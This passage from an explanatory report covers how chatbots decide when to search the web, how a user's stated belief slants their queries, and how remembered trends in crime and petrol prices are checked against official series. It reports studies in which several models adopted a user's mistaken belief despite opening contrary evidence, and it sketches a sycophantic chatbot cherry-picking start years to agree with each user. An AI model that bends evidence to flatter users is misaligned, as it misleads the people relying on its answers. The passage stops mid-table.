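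People reminiscing tend to say "used to" or "when I was a kid", which point to the past, and seldom mention this year's figures. If the result carries over to conversation, a chatbot may be less likely to search for "There used to be less crime" than for "Is the latest crime rate higher than in 1985?", even though checking either one requires much the same data.

That is an inference, since none of the questions tested a remembered trend. All five models are small or old by current standards, and each answered every question only once. Most had an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received it because of a software error.

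### Whether models judge their own needs well

The number of searches doesn't show whether a model searched at the right times. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by running each of seven models without search, with a compulsory search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The main task was to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Another model checked the claims in each reply online, and the score was the average share of a reply's claims that it judged correct.

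They also worked out what each model would have scored if it had made the better choice every time. The table gives results for five of the seven, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
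| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but scored no better than without searching. It seems to have searched for many of the wrong subjects. Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was choosing when to search.

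The last column is an upper limit that no model could reach in practice, because it is calculated by choosing the better of two answers after both have been scored. Some of the gap must also be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from one run to the next, and the better of two varying scores will tend to be higher than either one alone even if searching makes no difference.

Wu and colleagues distinguish needing a search from benefiting from one. A model needs a search if its unaided answer falls below a set standard. The benefit is the score with search minus the score without it, which can be negative if the results make a good answer worse. They also asked the models beforehand whether they knew the answer or needed help. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need for help, and it sometimes searched after replying that it needed none.

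Models may hold better information about what they don't know than their behaviour suggests. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed help. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own report. When the classifier controlled whether GPT-OSS-120B searched, the search rate rose from 30% to 72% and the score from 0.72 to 0.76. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The classifier didn't help models that already searched nearly every time, such as Llama.

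### Developers' published rules

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, lists the kinds of request that should lead to a search, including "current prices, rates, scores, or statistics", recent news, and information about organisations or products that may have changed. Claude should answer directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts, and in "conversational turns and greetings".

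A nostalgic remark about crime fits both lists because it is conversation about a well-documented subject and also a claim about a current statistic. Which rule Claude follows probably depends on the remark's wording and the developer's instructions, since Anthropic lets developers encourage Claude to search more readily or to prefer answering directly.

Developers can also limit the number of searches in each turn. According to Anthropic, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparative research can take ten or more. Checking a remembered trend requires data from at least two dates, possibly from more than one official record, so a tight limit could stop the check partway through.

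ChatGPT has similar room for judgment, since OpenAI's rule is that it may search when a question would benefit from current information. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, searching in workplaces and universities also depends on the organisation's settings and the user's permissions. Elsewhere, search is available within usage limits, even to people who are on the free plan or haven't signed in.

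Users can request a search themselves. OpenAI lets them select Search from the tools menu before sending a message and, in some cases, rerun an existing reply with web results. Anthropic's list of reasons to search includes an explicit request to look something up. Adding "please check the latest figures" to a complaint about crime should make a search much more likely, but users who trust their memory may see no reason to ask.

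### Familiar subjects with missing years

Questions about trends in crime and prices are particularly difficult because a model's training data stops before the present. It may cover nearly all of the relevant history but lack the recent years needed to answer the question. Such questions, for example "Has car theft got worse since 2014?", fall between the two kinds that Pathirage and Srijomkwan used, which were about either timeless facts or particular news stories.

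Models probably often treat such questions as familiar and answer from memory. The two better models hardly ever searched for well-known facts, and a question about crime since the 1980s is more like those than like a question about one day's metal prices. However, this is an inference, because no study seems to have measured how often models search when asked about trends in crime or prices.

Answering from memory is risky only if data from the years after a model's knowledge ends could reverse the answer. Suppose a model's knowledge of American crime rates ends with the 2023 figures, and a user makes two claims in 2026.

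| Claim | Starting rate per 100,000 | Rate in 2023 | Change after 2023 that would reverse the answer | Actual change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Burglary is more common than in 2006" | 731.7 | 253.2 | A rise of 189% | A fall of 24% |
| "Car theft is more common than in 2014" | 215.0 | 321.9 | A fall of 33% | A fall of 39% |

The model could safely reject the burglary claim without searching, because the rate would have had to almost triple in two years for the claim to be true. But without searching, it would wrongly agree with the user about car theft, which fell by roughly a third in two years. That fall may have seemed unlikely, and only newer figures would show it.

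A model can confirm from memory that food costs more than it did in 1985, but it needs recent figures to judge whether prices are rising faster than they did last year.

To make this judgment, a model needs today's date and a rough estimate of when its training data ends. A model that mistakes the current date for a future one can't work out how many years of crime figures it is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have made this mistake on some news questions. It answered "Not enough information" on 79 of them after apparently searching, and in 31 of those cases the reason it gave referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. The test software may have kept the search results from reaching its final answer, so the model may not be at fault.

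## How the user's belief shapes the search

A chatbot that searches for evidence can still find only evidence that supports the user's belief. When a user asks "Why has crime got so much worse?", the belief in the question can affect the query the chatbot writes, the results the search engine returns, the pages the chatbot opens and how it uses them. A slant at an early stage is hard to correct later, because the chatbot can't open a page that its queries never returned.

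### The stages of a search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. The table gives averages for messages that led to a search.

| Chatbot | Queries per message | Results per query | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 19.9% |
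| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34.1% |

The chatbots condensed long messages into short queries, nearly all of them under 15 words. The words in the first query came mainly from the user's latest message and the conversation before it, so several messages complaining about crime may influence the query even if the latest one is neutral. Later queries borrowed more words from earlier search results, so slanted results from the first search can slant the next query. Later queries were also more specific about dates, places and names. That should help with trend claims, which users tend to leave vague.

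Search results depend on the chatbot as well as the query. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. The same question about crime might therefore turn up residents' anecdotes in one chatbot but not in another.

Users see only part of this process. Depending on the chatbot and the test, between 14% and 53% of the claims in a reply from ChatGPT, Claude or Grok were supported only by pages that the chatbot had found but not cited. A user who opens every link may therefore still miss the page that shaped the answer.

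### Two queries about crime

A chatbot could turn a complaint about crime into the query "why is crime rising" or the query "crime rate by year". Suppose a simple search engine ranks pages by how many of the query's words appear in their titles. The four titles below are invented.

| Page title | Words shared with "why is crime rising" | Words shared with "crime rate by year" |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is crime rising in our cities?" | 4 | 1 |
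| "Residents fear crime is rising" | 3 | 1 |
| "Violent crime rate by year, 1985–2025" | 1 | 4 |
| "Crime rate falls for third year" | 1 | 3 |

If the chatbot reads only the top two results, the two queries give it completely different pages.

Modern search engines do much more than count words, but a page explaining why something rose is still a close match for a question that assumes it did. The query "crime rate by year" doesn't specify whether the rate rose or fell, so it matches a page showing a rise as well as one showing a fall.

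Slanted wording can also change an answer even when the chatbot does not search. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models' accuracy shifted depending on whether a question asked for evidence supporting or challenging a view.

### What people type

People's own searches lean towards their beliefs, though often only slightly. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as future crime rates and petrol prices, then wrote a query they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned.

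People who expected more crime tended to write queries that leaned that way, but the correlation was only 0.13, so beliefs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the queries. Just 9% of the crime queries leaned in either direction. For petrol prices, the correlation was 0.23, and 16% of the queries leaned one way or the other.

Using a slanted query had a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned other participants to search Google for either "crime rates will go up" or "crime rates will go down", so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards their beliefs differed in the direction of their queries, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime and 0.54 in a parallel study of petrol prices. When 774 people instead read ChatGPT 3.5's answers to slanted queries, the gap was 0.53 for both topics, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

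Few people seem to search deliberately for confirmation of what they already believe. In the studies that asked about motives, only 5 to 11% said they had chosen their query for that reason. A user who asks why crime is rising may want to learn about crime and not notice their assumption that it is rising.

These searches were about future crime, for which there are no records yet. If people searched about past crime, both queries could lead to the same official figures, which might narrow the gap. But people may hold on to a memory more firmly than a forecast.

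People may also ask chatbots more specific questions than they ask search engines. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants using ChatGPT to learn about a topic began with a narrow query in 32 of 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 for participants using Google. Narrow queries were specific, often to the person's own situation, but not necessarily slanted.

A chatbot can remove the slant from a user's query by rewriting it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing changed "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". It didn't do this consistently, though, and slanted queries about caffeine still affected what its users believed.

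### A planted belief

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, traced the stage at which a user's mistaken belief causes problems. Their study covered 10 models and 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events. The experiment on users' beliefs used 200 of those collections.

Each of the 200 came with a question, such as who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents were first-hand records from the time that named the true author, three were later attributions to someone else, and the rest were irrelevant. Remembered trends can involve a similar conflict between figures from the 1980s and later writing about that decade.

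A model could make up to eight tool calls. Each call could either run a keyword search, which returned up to three results, or open a document. In one version of the test, the model received only the question. In another, the user also stated a mistaken belief about who the author was, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

The table shows how many percentage points three rates fell when the user stated the wrong belief. Counter-evidence here means a document that names the true author.

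| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence among the results | Counter-evidence opened | Where the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Finding it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Finding it |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Using it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Using it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Using it |
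| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No detected loss |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No detected loss |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No detected loss |

A negative figure means the rate rose. Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were empty.

When the prompt included the user's belief, the two GPT models mostly searched for the user's answer and seldom found evidence against it. With the belief, 79% of Luna's queries contained the wrong author's name, compared with 14% without it, and the share of Luna's trials that turned up counter-evidence fell from 76% to 20.5%. Both models usually answered correctly when they found the evidence. Luna gave the user's answer in 12% of the 41 trials where it opened a document naming the true author, and Sol never did so in 66 such trials.

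Qwen3-Next's searches still returned counter-evidence in 66% of trials, but it opened any in only 25.5%, down from 58%. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened counter-evidence and still gave the user's answer more often than before. Even in trials where GLM-5 opened counter-evidence, its share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 25%. The problem there is how much weight a model gives the evidence compared with the user's claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes a similar pattern in health questions, where a false assumption in the question often outweighed helpful documents.

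The results for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are encouraging, since the margins of error rule out a loss of more than 2 points for any of them. Sonnet 5 was easily swayed in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where it couldn't search. The two tests differ in many ways, but being able to look up the answer, and being asked to, may have helped Sonnet 5 here.

Xiao and Yu also tested cases where the user's belief was correct, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most, and its accuracy was about 74 points higher when the user named the right person than when the user named the wrong one.

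### How far this applies to real searches

The facts were invented, so the models' training data could not contradict the user's belief. A model trained on data showing that the American murder rate fell might search more sceptically when a user says it rose. The documents were also short, with a median of 17 or 18 words. An official crime report is much longer, and the relevant figure may be in a table or a footnote.

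The keyword search is a bigger problem, because a query containing the wrong author's name brings back documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether the GPT models were looking for confirmation or just copying the user's words into a search tool that rewarded copying. Copying "crime" and "rate" would do little harm, since those words appear both in pages reporting a rise in crime and in pages disputing one, but copying "rising" could do more.

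Mistaken questions also seem to make chatbots less accurate on the live web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about recent BBC News stories. Models that answered 88 to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19 to 70% correctly when the question contained a subtle false detail, of the kind a user might misremember. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

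On the ordinary questions, more than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page, and models that found it almost always answered correctly. But those questions asked about single facts in news stories, and a model checking a trend may find the right page and still choose the wrong years.

### Which result comes first

Search results can mislead a model even when the user has stated no belief. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu made the first search always return the same three documents. One supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was irrelevant. Only the order of the right and wrong documents varied, and each model could make at most three tool calls.

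Putting the wrong document first made nine of the 10 models more likely to give the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66.0 percentage points. Missing responses made the result for Fable 5 unreliable. When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, its order made no detectable difference except for Qwen3-Next, which gave the wrong answer 7.5 percentage points more often. The comparison isn't exact, because models given the full text also didn't have to open documents.

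The Claude models that had resisted the planted belief were still affected by the order of the documents. When the wrong document came first, the wrong-answer rate rose by 26.0 points for Opus 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 15.0 for Sonnet 5. In that condition, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 where it did not. Opening one more page might have prevented many of its errors. This was often not enough for MiniMax, which gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

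When a chatbot checks a claimed trend, the wording of the query and the order of the results can together lead it away from the data. A search for "why is crime rising" may rank an opinion column above the official table, and a chatbot that searches only briefly may read just the column.

Earlier searches can also keep a model from switching to a more useful line of search. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten unproductive search steps. Eight of them were then less likely to switch to a useful line of search than after an equally long record of irrelevant steps. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven.

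The problem may be worse in longer research tasks, because what a model reads early affects what it looks for next and when it stops. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this by scoring each document from −1 (strong evidence against a claim) to +1 (strong evidence for it), then comparing the average score of the documents an agent read with the average of all those available.

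Suppose four of ten documents fully support a claim (+1 each) and six fully oppose it (−1 each). The average is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. An agent that reads three of the supporting documents and one of the opposing ones gets (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. It could cite all four accurately and still wrongly conclude that the evidence favors the claim.

Across 200 questions from systematic reviews, changing which side's studies came first shifted the average score of the documents the agents read by about 0.24. Xiao and colleagues devised a statistical correction that reduced the shift by 39%. The correction requires a record of how likely the agent was to select each document, which someone using an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

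### Testing a belief by looking for support

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's own belief. In a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the hidden rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. That set fits their guess, but it also fits the real rule, which is any three increasing numbers, so they can't tell from it whether their guess is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess was too narrow.

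Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eight models on similar puzzles, running three of them both with and without reasoning. In every setting, every model proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than sets that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories, so a model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category was animals. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of 100 games and expected only 27% of its tests to confirm its guess. Models without built-in reasoning expected 66 to 82% of their tests to confirm their guesses, and they succeeded in 33 to 41% of games.

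Looking for confirmation may not be the main reason weaker models fail. Jhaveri and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised success rates without making models try to disprove their guesses more often. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, asking models to state their own guess before searching had little consistent effect on accuracy, though the models had almost nothing to base a guess on.

A test meant to confirm a guess can still be useful. Both studies of these puzzles cite Klayman and Ha, who showed in 1987 that such a test can disprove a guess that is too broad. The test is useless only if its result would be the same whether or not the guess was true.

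A search for towns where burglary has gone up is useless for testing whether burglary has risen nationally, because it will probably find some even in a year when the national rate fell. But "has burglary risen since 2006" could be a good query if it brings up the national figures, because they might show a fall. A chatbot can therefore repeat the user's belief in its query and still test it fairly.

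### Ways to broaden the search

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, each time with the wrong belief in the user's message. One told the model to search for evidence against its leading answer before replying. The other told it to open at least one source supporting each answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Correct answers when told to seek opposing evidence | Counter-evidence opened under that instruction | Correct answers when told to read both sides |
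|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

When told to seek opposing evidence, Sol recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost. With the same instruction, GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost, although it opened hardly any more opposing sources, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax opened more opposing sources but became less accurate. A developer who only counted the opposing sources a chatbot read would have recorded MiniMax's result as an improvement.

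Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. They didn't try the instructions with users who were right, so telling a chatbot to look for opposing evidence might also raise its false correction rate.

Jhaveri and colleagues got a similar improvement on the number puzzles by borrowing methods that psychologists use with people. One method was to try a set of numbers opposite to the previous set in some respect. The methods raised average success from 42% to 56% for models that reasoned before answering, but had mixed results for models that didn't.

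People are harder to help with instructions alone. Leung and Urminsky found that a second search didn't weaken the link between people's original and final beliefs about caffeine. Asking people to imagine the opposite query's results before they searched roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks.

Changing the search results weakened the link between users' original and final beliefs without asking anything of the users. In one study, 751 people each wrote a query about caffeine, but half then had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead. In that half, original beliefs predicted final beliefs less strongly than among people who used their own queries.

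In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. Half received a short answer focused on their query, and the other half received an equally short answer that covered several perspectives. The broader answers left people with a more positive view of how mental ability changes with age (an average of 3.98, compared with 3.40). Both groups rated the answers about equally useful and relevant.

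These studies show that broader results change people's beliefs, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate. Covering both sides makes sense for caffeine, which has benefits and risks, but less so for the American murder rate since 1985, where the records agree and a balanced selection of articles would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. For a claim like that, a chatbot would do better to search for the rate by year.

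## How a claim is checked against a time series

When a chatbot finds a table of relevant figures, it can rarely compare the user's remark with them directly. The user might say "Petrol costs far more than it used to", while the table has a price for nearly every month since 1978. The chatbot has to choose a series and a place, set the start and end of the comparison period, and convert the figures into units that suit the claim. Computing the change is then easy, but the earlier choices can reverse the verdict, so the right answer may be "true, but only if you start from this year".

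American petrol is a useful example because official prices go back decades and have fallen as well as risen.

### Choosing the series

At least two official series cover the price of petrol in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages all grades across American cities, and US Inflation Calculator's *Gasoline Inflation in the United States* lists its figures from 1978. The Energy Information Administration publishes a national average for regular petrol. FRED's *US Regular All Formulations Gas Price* lists that series from 1992, so a chatbot can't use it to test a claim about the 1980s.

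Either series works for a later start date, as long as the chatbot doesn't mix them. In 1998 the bureau's average was $1.115 a gallon and the EIA's was $1.030. In 2025 the bureau's was $3.396, and the EIA's was $3.10, according to the EIA's *In 2025, U.S. retail gasoline prices decreased for third consecutive year* (2026). That is a rise of 205% in the bureau's series and 201% in the EIA's. A chatbot that combined the EIA's 1998 figure with the bureau's 2025 figure would get 230%, and the opposite mix would give 178%.

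The two series can disagree even when a chatbot uses each one consistently. Between 2012 and 2025 the price fell by 8% in the bureau's series and by 14% in the EIA's, if the EIA's starting point is the $3.618 in its *Retail Motor Gasoline and On-Highway Diesel Fuel Prices* (2018). The series cover different grades and places. Both support the claim that petrol got cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the series.

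The product may also have changed. In 1980, leaded regular petrol averaged $1.19 a gallon and unleaded $1.25. A driver who remembers the leaded price has in mind a fuel that filling stations no longer sell for ordinary cars.

According to a note in FRED's *Average Price*, average prices are best for measuring the price level in a particular month, and a price index is more appropriate for measuring change. Here the two give similar results. Petrol prices fell by about 8% from December 2012 to December 2025 if we multiply together the yearly changes in the index, and by about 6% if we compare the average prices for those two months.

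### One price in three units

Suppose the user started driving in 1980, and the chatbot compares that year with 2025. The price as charged rose from $1.221 to $3.396.

To adjust for general inflation, the chatbot needs a consumer price index for both years. The Economic Report of the President's *Hours and earnings in private nonagricultural industries, 1980–2025* (2026) lists average weekly pay both in the dollars of each year and in 1982–84 dollars. Dividing the first by the second gives the index used in the table, 82.9 for 1980 and 315.6 for 2025 (1982–84 = 100). The 1980 price in 2025 dollars is 1.221 × 315.6 / 82.9, or $4.65.

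The same table gives average hourly pay of $6.84 in 1980 and $31.35 in 2025. A gallon cost 60 × 1.221 / 6.84 = 10.7 minutes of pay in 1980 and 60 × 3.396 / 31.35 = 6.5 minutes in 2025.

| Price of a gallon | 1980 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As charged | $1.22 | $3.40 | +178% |
| In 2025 dollars | $4.65 | $3.40 | −27% |
| In minutes of average pay | 10.7 | 6.5 | −39% |

The price of petrol nearly tripled, but other prices rose more, so petrol became cheaper relative to them. Pay rose about 20% more than prices did, so the fall is larger when petrol's price is measured in minutes of pay.

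The user's words should decide which row answers the claim. "A gallon cost about a dollar when I started driving" is about the price at the pump, and the user is roughly right. "I can't afford to fill the tank the way I could in 1980" is about pay, and for the average worker it was false in 2025. "Petrol costs far more than it used to" could mean either. A chatbot that gave only the first row would confirm a complaint about affordability with figures that don't measure it. If it gave only the last row, it would correct an accurate memory of the pump price.

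Each adjustment involves a choice. The pay figures cover production and non-supervisory workers, who hold about four-fifths of private-sector jobs outside farming. The table also has a series for all employees, but it starts in 2007, too late for this comparison. The number of minutes would be different for someone on the minimum wage. The price index behind the pay figures tracks the spending of wage earners and clerical workers. For the broader index, which covers all urban consumers, the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) gives an average of 82.4 in 1980, and *US CPI* gives 322.0 in 2025. Using the broader index puts the 1980 price at $4.77 instead of $4.65, which doesn't affect the verdict.

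Published tables can also contain mistakes. In the text of the Idaho table, the index for February 1983 is 22.0, between 97.8 for January and 97.9 for March. A chatbot that used February as its starting point would conclude that consumer prices had more than quadrupled by March. Comparing the figure with those for the months on either side would catch the error.

### Moving the start date

Suppose three drivers, born in 1962, 1980 and 1994, make the same complaint about petrol in a conversation about 2025. Each started driving at 18. The table shows how the price changed between each driver's first year of driving and 2025. The bottom row gives the number of start years, out of the 45 from 1980 to 2024, that would show a rise.

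| Start year | As charged | Adjusted for inflation | In minutes of average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | +178% | −27% | −39% |
| 1998 | +205% | +54% | +26% |
| 2012 | −8% | −34% | −42% |
| Start years that show a rise | 38 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 |

The driver who started in 1998 is right in all three units because petrol was unusually cheap that year. The driver who started in 2012 is wrong in all three because petrol was unusually expensive then. Whether the oldest driver is right depends on the unit.

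The bottom row is a better basis for a general verdict than any single year. If "petrol costs more than it used to" refers to pump prices, it is true for every start year except 2011 to 2014 and 2022 to 2024. If it refers to affordability, it is true for only about a third of start years, mostly between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s.

A missing figure can sometimes be ignored. The bureau has no price for October 2025 because government funding had lapsed, so its average for the year covers eleven months. The gap hardly affects the comparison with 2012, because petrol would have had to cost about $6.98 in October to raise the 2025 average to the 2012 level.

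The end date matters too. In an article in January 2026, the EIA reported that the price of regular petrol had fallen for the third year in a row. By April 2026 the bureau's average for all grades was $4.409, and its petrol index was 28.4% higher than a year earlier. A chatbot that relied on the January article that spring would have told users that prices were falling when they were rising sharply.

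For the youngest driver, the rise reversed the finding on pump prices. Petrol was 11% more expensive in April 2026 than in April 2012, when it averaged $3.976 a gallon. But it was still more affordable relative to pay. Even at the average hourly pay of $31.83 in December 2025, a gallon at the April 2026 price took 8.3 minutes of work to buy, compared with 11.2 minutes in 2012.

### Cherry-picked periods

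Cherry-picking means choosing a comparison period because it gives the desired answer. It can be done without misquoting any figures. For example, a person can start from 1998 to show that petrol has become unaffordable, or from 2012 to show the opposite.

People who rely on memory can produce the same distortion unintentionally, because their start date comes from their own life. If the driver born in 1980 makes a general claim about petrol prices, it still depends on one unusual year, 1998, even though the driver didn't choose that year for its low prices.

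A sycophantic chatbot could agree with all three drivers about pump prices by starting from 1980 for the oldest, 1998 for the second, and 2016 instead of 2012 for the youngest. Every figure would be correct and every link would work. To guard against this, a chatbot can choose the period based on the user's words before looking at the figures, then try other start years to see whether the verdict holds. If it doesn't know when the user's comparison begins, it can give the verdict for a range of start years.

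Comparing April of one year with April of another avoids seasonal differences, and averaging several years at each end of the comparison reduces the influence of one unusual year. But an average can hide what the user remembers. Someone who struggled to pay for petrol in June 2022, when it reached $5.149, wouldn't recognise their experience in a five-year average.

### TSVer

*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) tests how well models carry out these steps. It uses 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations, of which Africa Check, Full Fact and PolitiFact supplied the most. It also uses 400 time series from Our World in Data, a non-profit publication that compiles statistics on subjects such as health, population and emissions. The series are annual and average about 11,000 records each, because they cover many countries over many years.

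Strong and Vlachos started with about 6,000 claims and used software to pick out those that mentioned both numbers and times. They avoided claims that a single lookup could settle. One group of annotators read each claim alongside the original fact-checking article and marked the relevant series and years. Other annotators then saw the claim and the marked data, but not the article, and chose one of four verdicts:

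- the data support the claim
- the data refute it
- there isn't enough information
- the evidence conflicts, or the claim cherry-picks

They also wrote a justification, with the help of ready-made statistics and some statements that GPT-4o had drafted.

The annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.77 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The measure they used treats each of the four verdicts as equally likely by chance, so 0.77 means that two annotators looking at the same selected data still disagreed on about 17% of claims.

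Unlike the annotators who gave the verdicts, the models had to select the data themselves. Each model first read the titles and descriptions of the 400 series and listed the relevant ones. It then chose the countries and years, received that part of the data as tables, and wrote a verdict and an explanation. It never saw the fact-checking article. Strong and Vlachos set aside 24 claims as examples, which left 280 for the test.

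| Model | Correct verdicts | Retrieval score out of 100 | Series retrieved per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.57% | 27.87 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.86% | 25.83 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.29% | 11.03 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.21% | 3.19 | 112 |

Gemini got 178 verdicts right and GPT-5.2 got 176, which is not a meaningful difference. Both did only modestly better than a model could have done without looking at the data. The data refuted about 54% of the 304 claims, so a model that always answered "refuted" would score about 54% on a similar mix, roughly what Ministral 8B scored.

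The best models probably did worse on the rarer verdicts. When Strong and Vlachos weighted the four verdicts equally, using a measure that also counts false alarms, Gemini's score fell to 54.10 and GPT-5.2's to 52.63. One of the rarer verdicts covers cherry-picking, and it is the closest of the four to "true only from this start date".

Current models may do considerably better than these, but no later results on TSVer seem to have come out. The claims also differ from remembered trends, because public figures made many of them and professionals thought them worth checking. The claims tend to name a quantity or a date that a nostalgic user would leave out.

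### How TSVer scores retrieval

The retrieval score combines two measures. One is F1, which here measures how well the model chose the series. The other is the Jaccard index, which measures how well the model's years match the annotators'. It divides the number of years that both chose by the number that either chose. For each claim, the score is

F1 × the average Jaccard index over the correctly chosen series

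The overall score is the average over all claims, multiplied by 100.

Suppose the annotators marked two series as relevant, and a model picks both plus one that isn't. It has found every relevant series, but only two of its three choices are right, so its F1 is 0.8. For one relevant series, the annotators chose 1990 to 2020 and the model chose 1990 to 2019, so they share 30 of 31 years. For the other, the annotators chose 2000 to 2020 and the model chose 2010 to 2020, so they share 11 of 21. The average overlap is (30/31 + 11/21) / 2, or about 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.60.

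Multiplying the two measures makes the score strict. A model with an F1 of 0.53 and an average overlap of 0.53 on every claim would score about 28, close to Gemini's result. A model that picks the wrong series loses marks for retrieval but can still judge the claim correctly. For example, it might use total emissions instead of emissions per person when both have fallen. This may partly explain why Gemini's percentage of correct verdicts was more than double its retrieval score.

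The score can also be too generous. The example of 30 shared years out of 31 comes from a claim Boris Johnson made in 2021 about Britain's emissions and economic growth. Gemini chose 1990 to 2019 and judged that the data supported the claim. The annotators and the original fact-checkers included 2020, when the pandemic had an extraordinary effect on the figures, and disagreed with Gemini's verdict. Gemini was wrong despite the 97% overlap because it left out 2020.

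Weaker models failed mainly by retrieving too much data. Llama 3.1 8B picked more than a quarter of the available series for an average claim, and in 42.5% of cases the data was more text than it could process. Even for Gemini, which can take in about a million tokens (the fragments of text that models work with), the complete series would have fitted in only 31% of cases. A chatbot therefore has to choose which countries and years to retrieve rather than read everything.

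### Two designs for fetching figures

TSVer's models had to read tables and write out their conclusions. Another approach is to let a database supply the numbers. Google tried two versions of this in 2024 with DataGemma, a set of small models that its researchers trained to use Data Commons. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes both designs and reports tests of them on 101 questions that the researchers wrote themselves.

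In the first design, retrieval interleaved generation, the model answers as usual but writes a short question for the database beside each statistic. Other software converts that question into a database query, and the official figure appears next to the model's own so the user can compare them.

The other design, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches the data before writing an answer. A small model turns the user's question into several questions for Data Commons, such as "What is the life expectancy in each country?" Data Commons returns tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads them and writes the reply. The tables and the user's question together averaged 38,000 tokens.

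| Design | What Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
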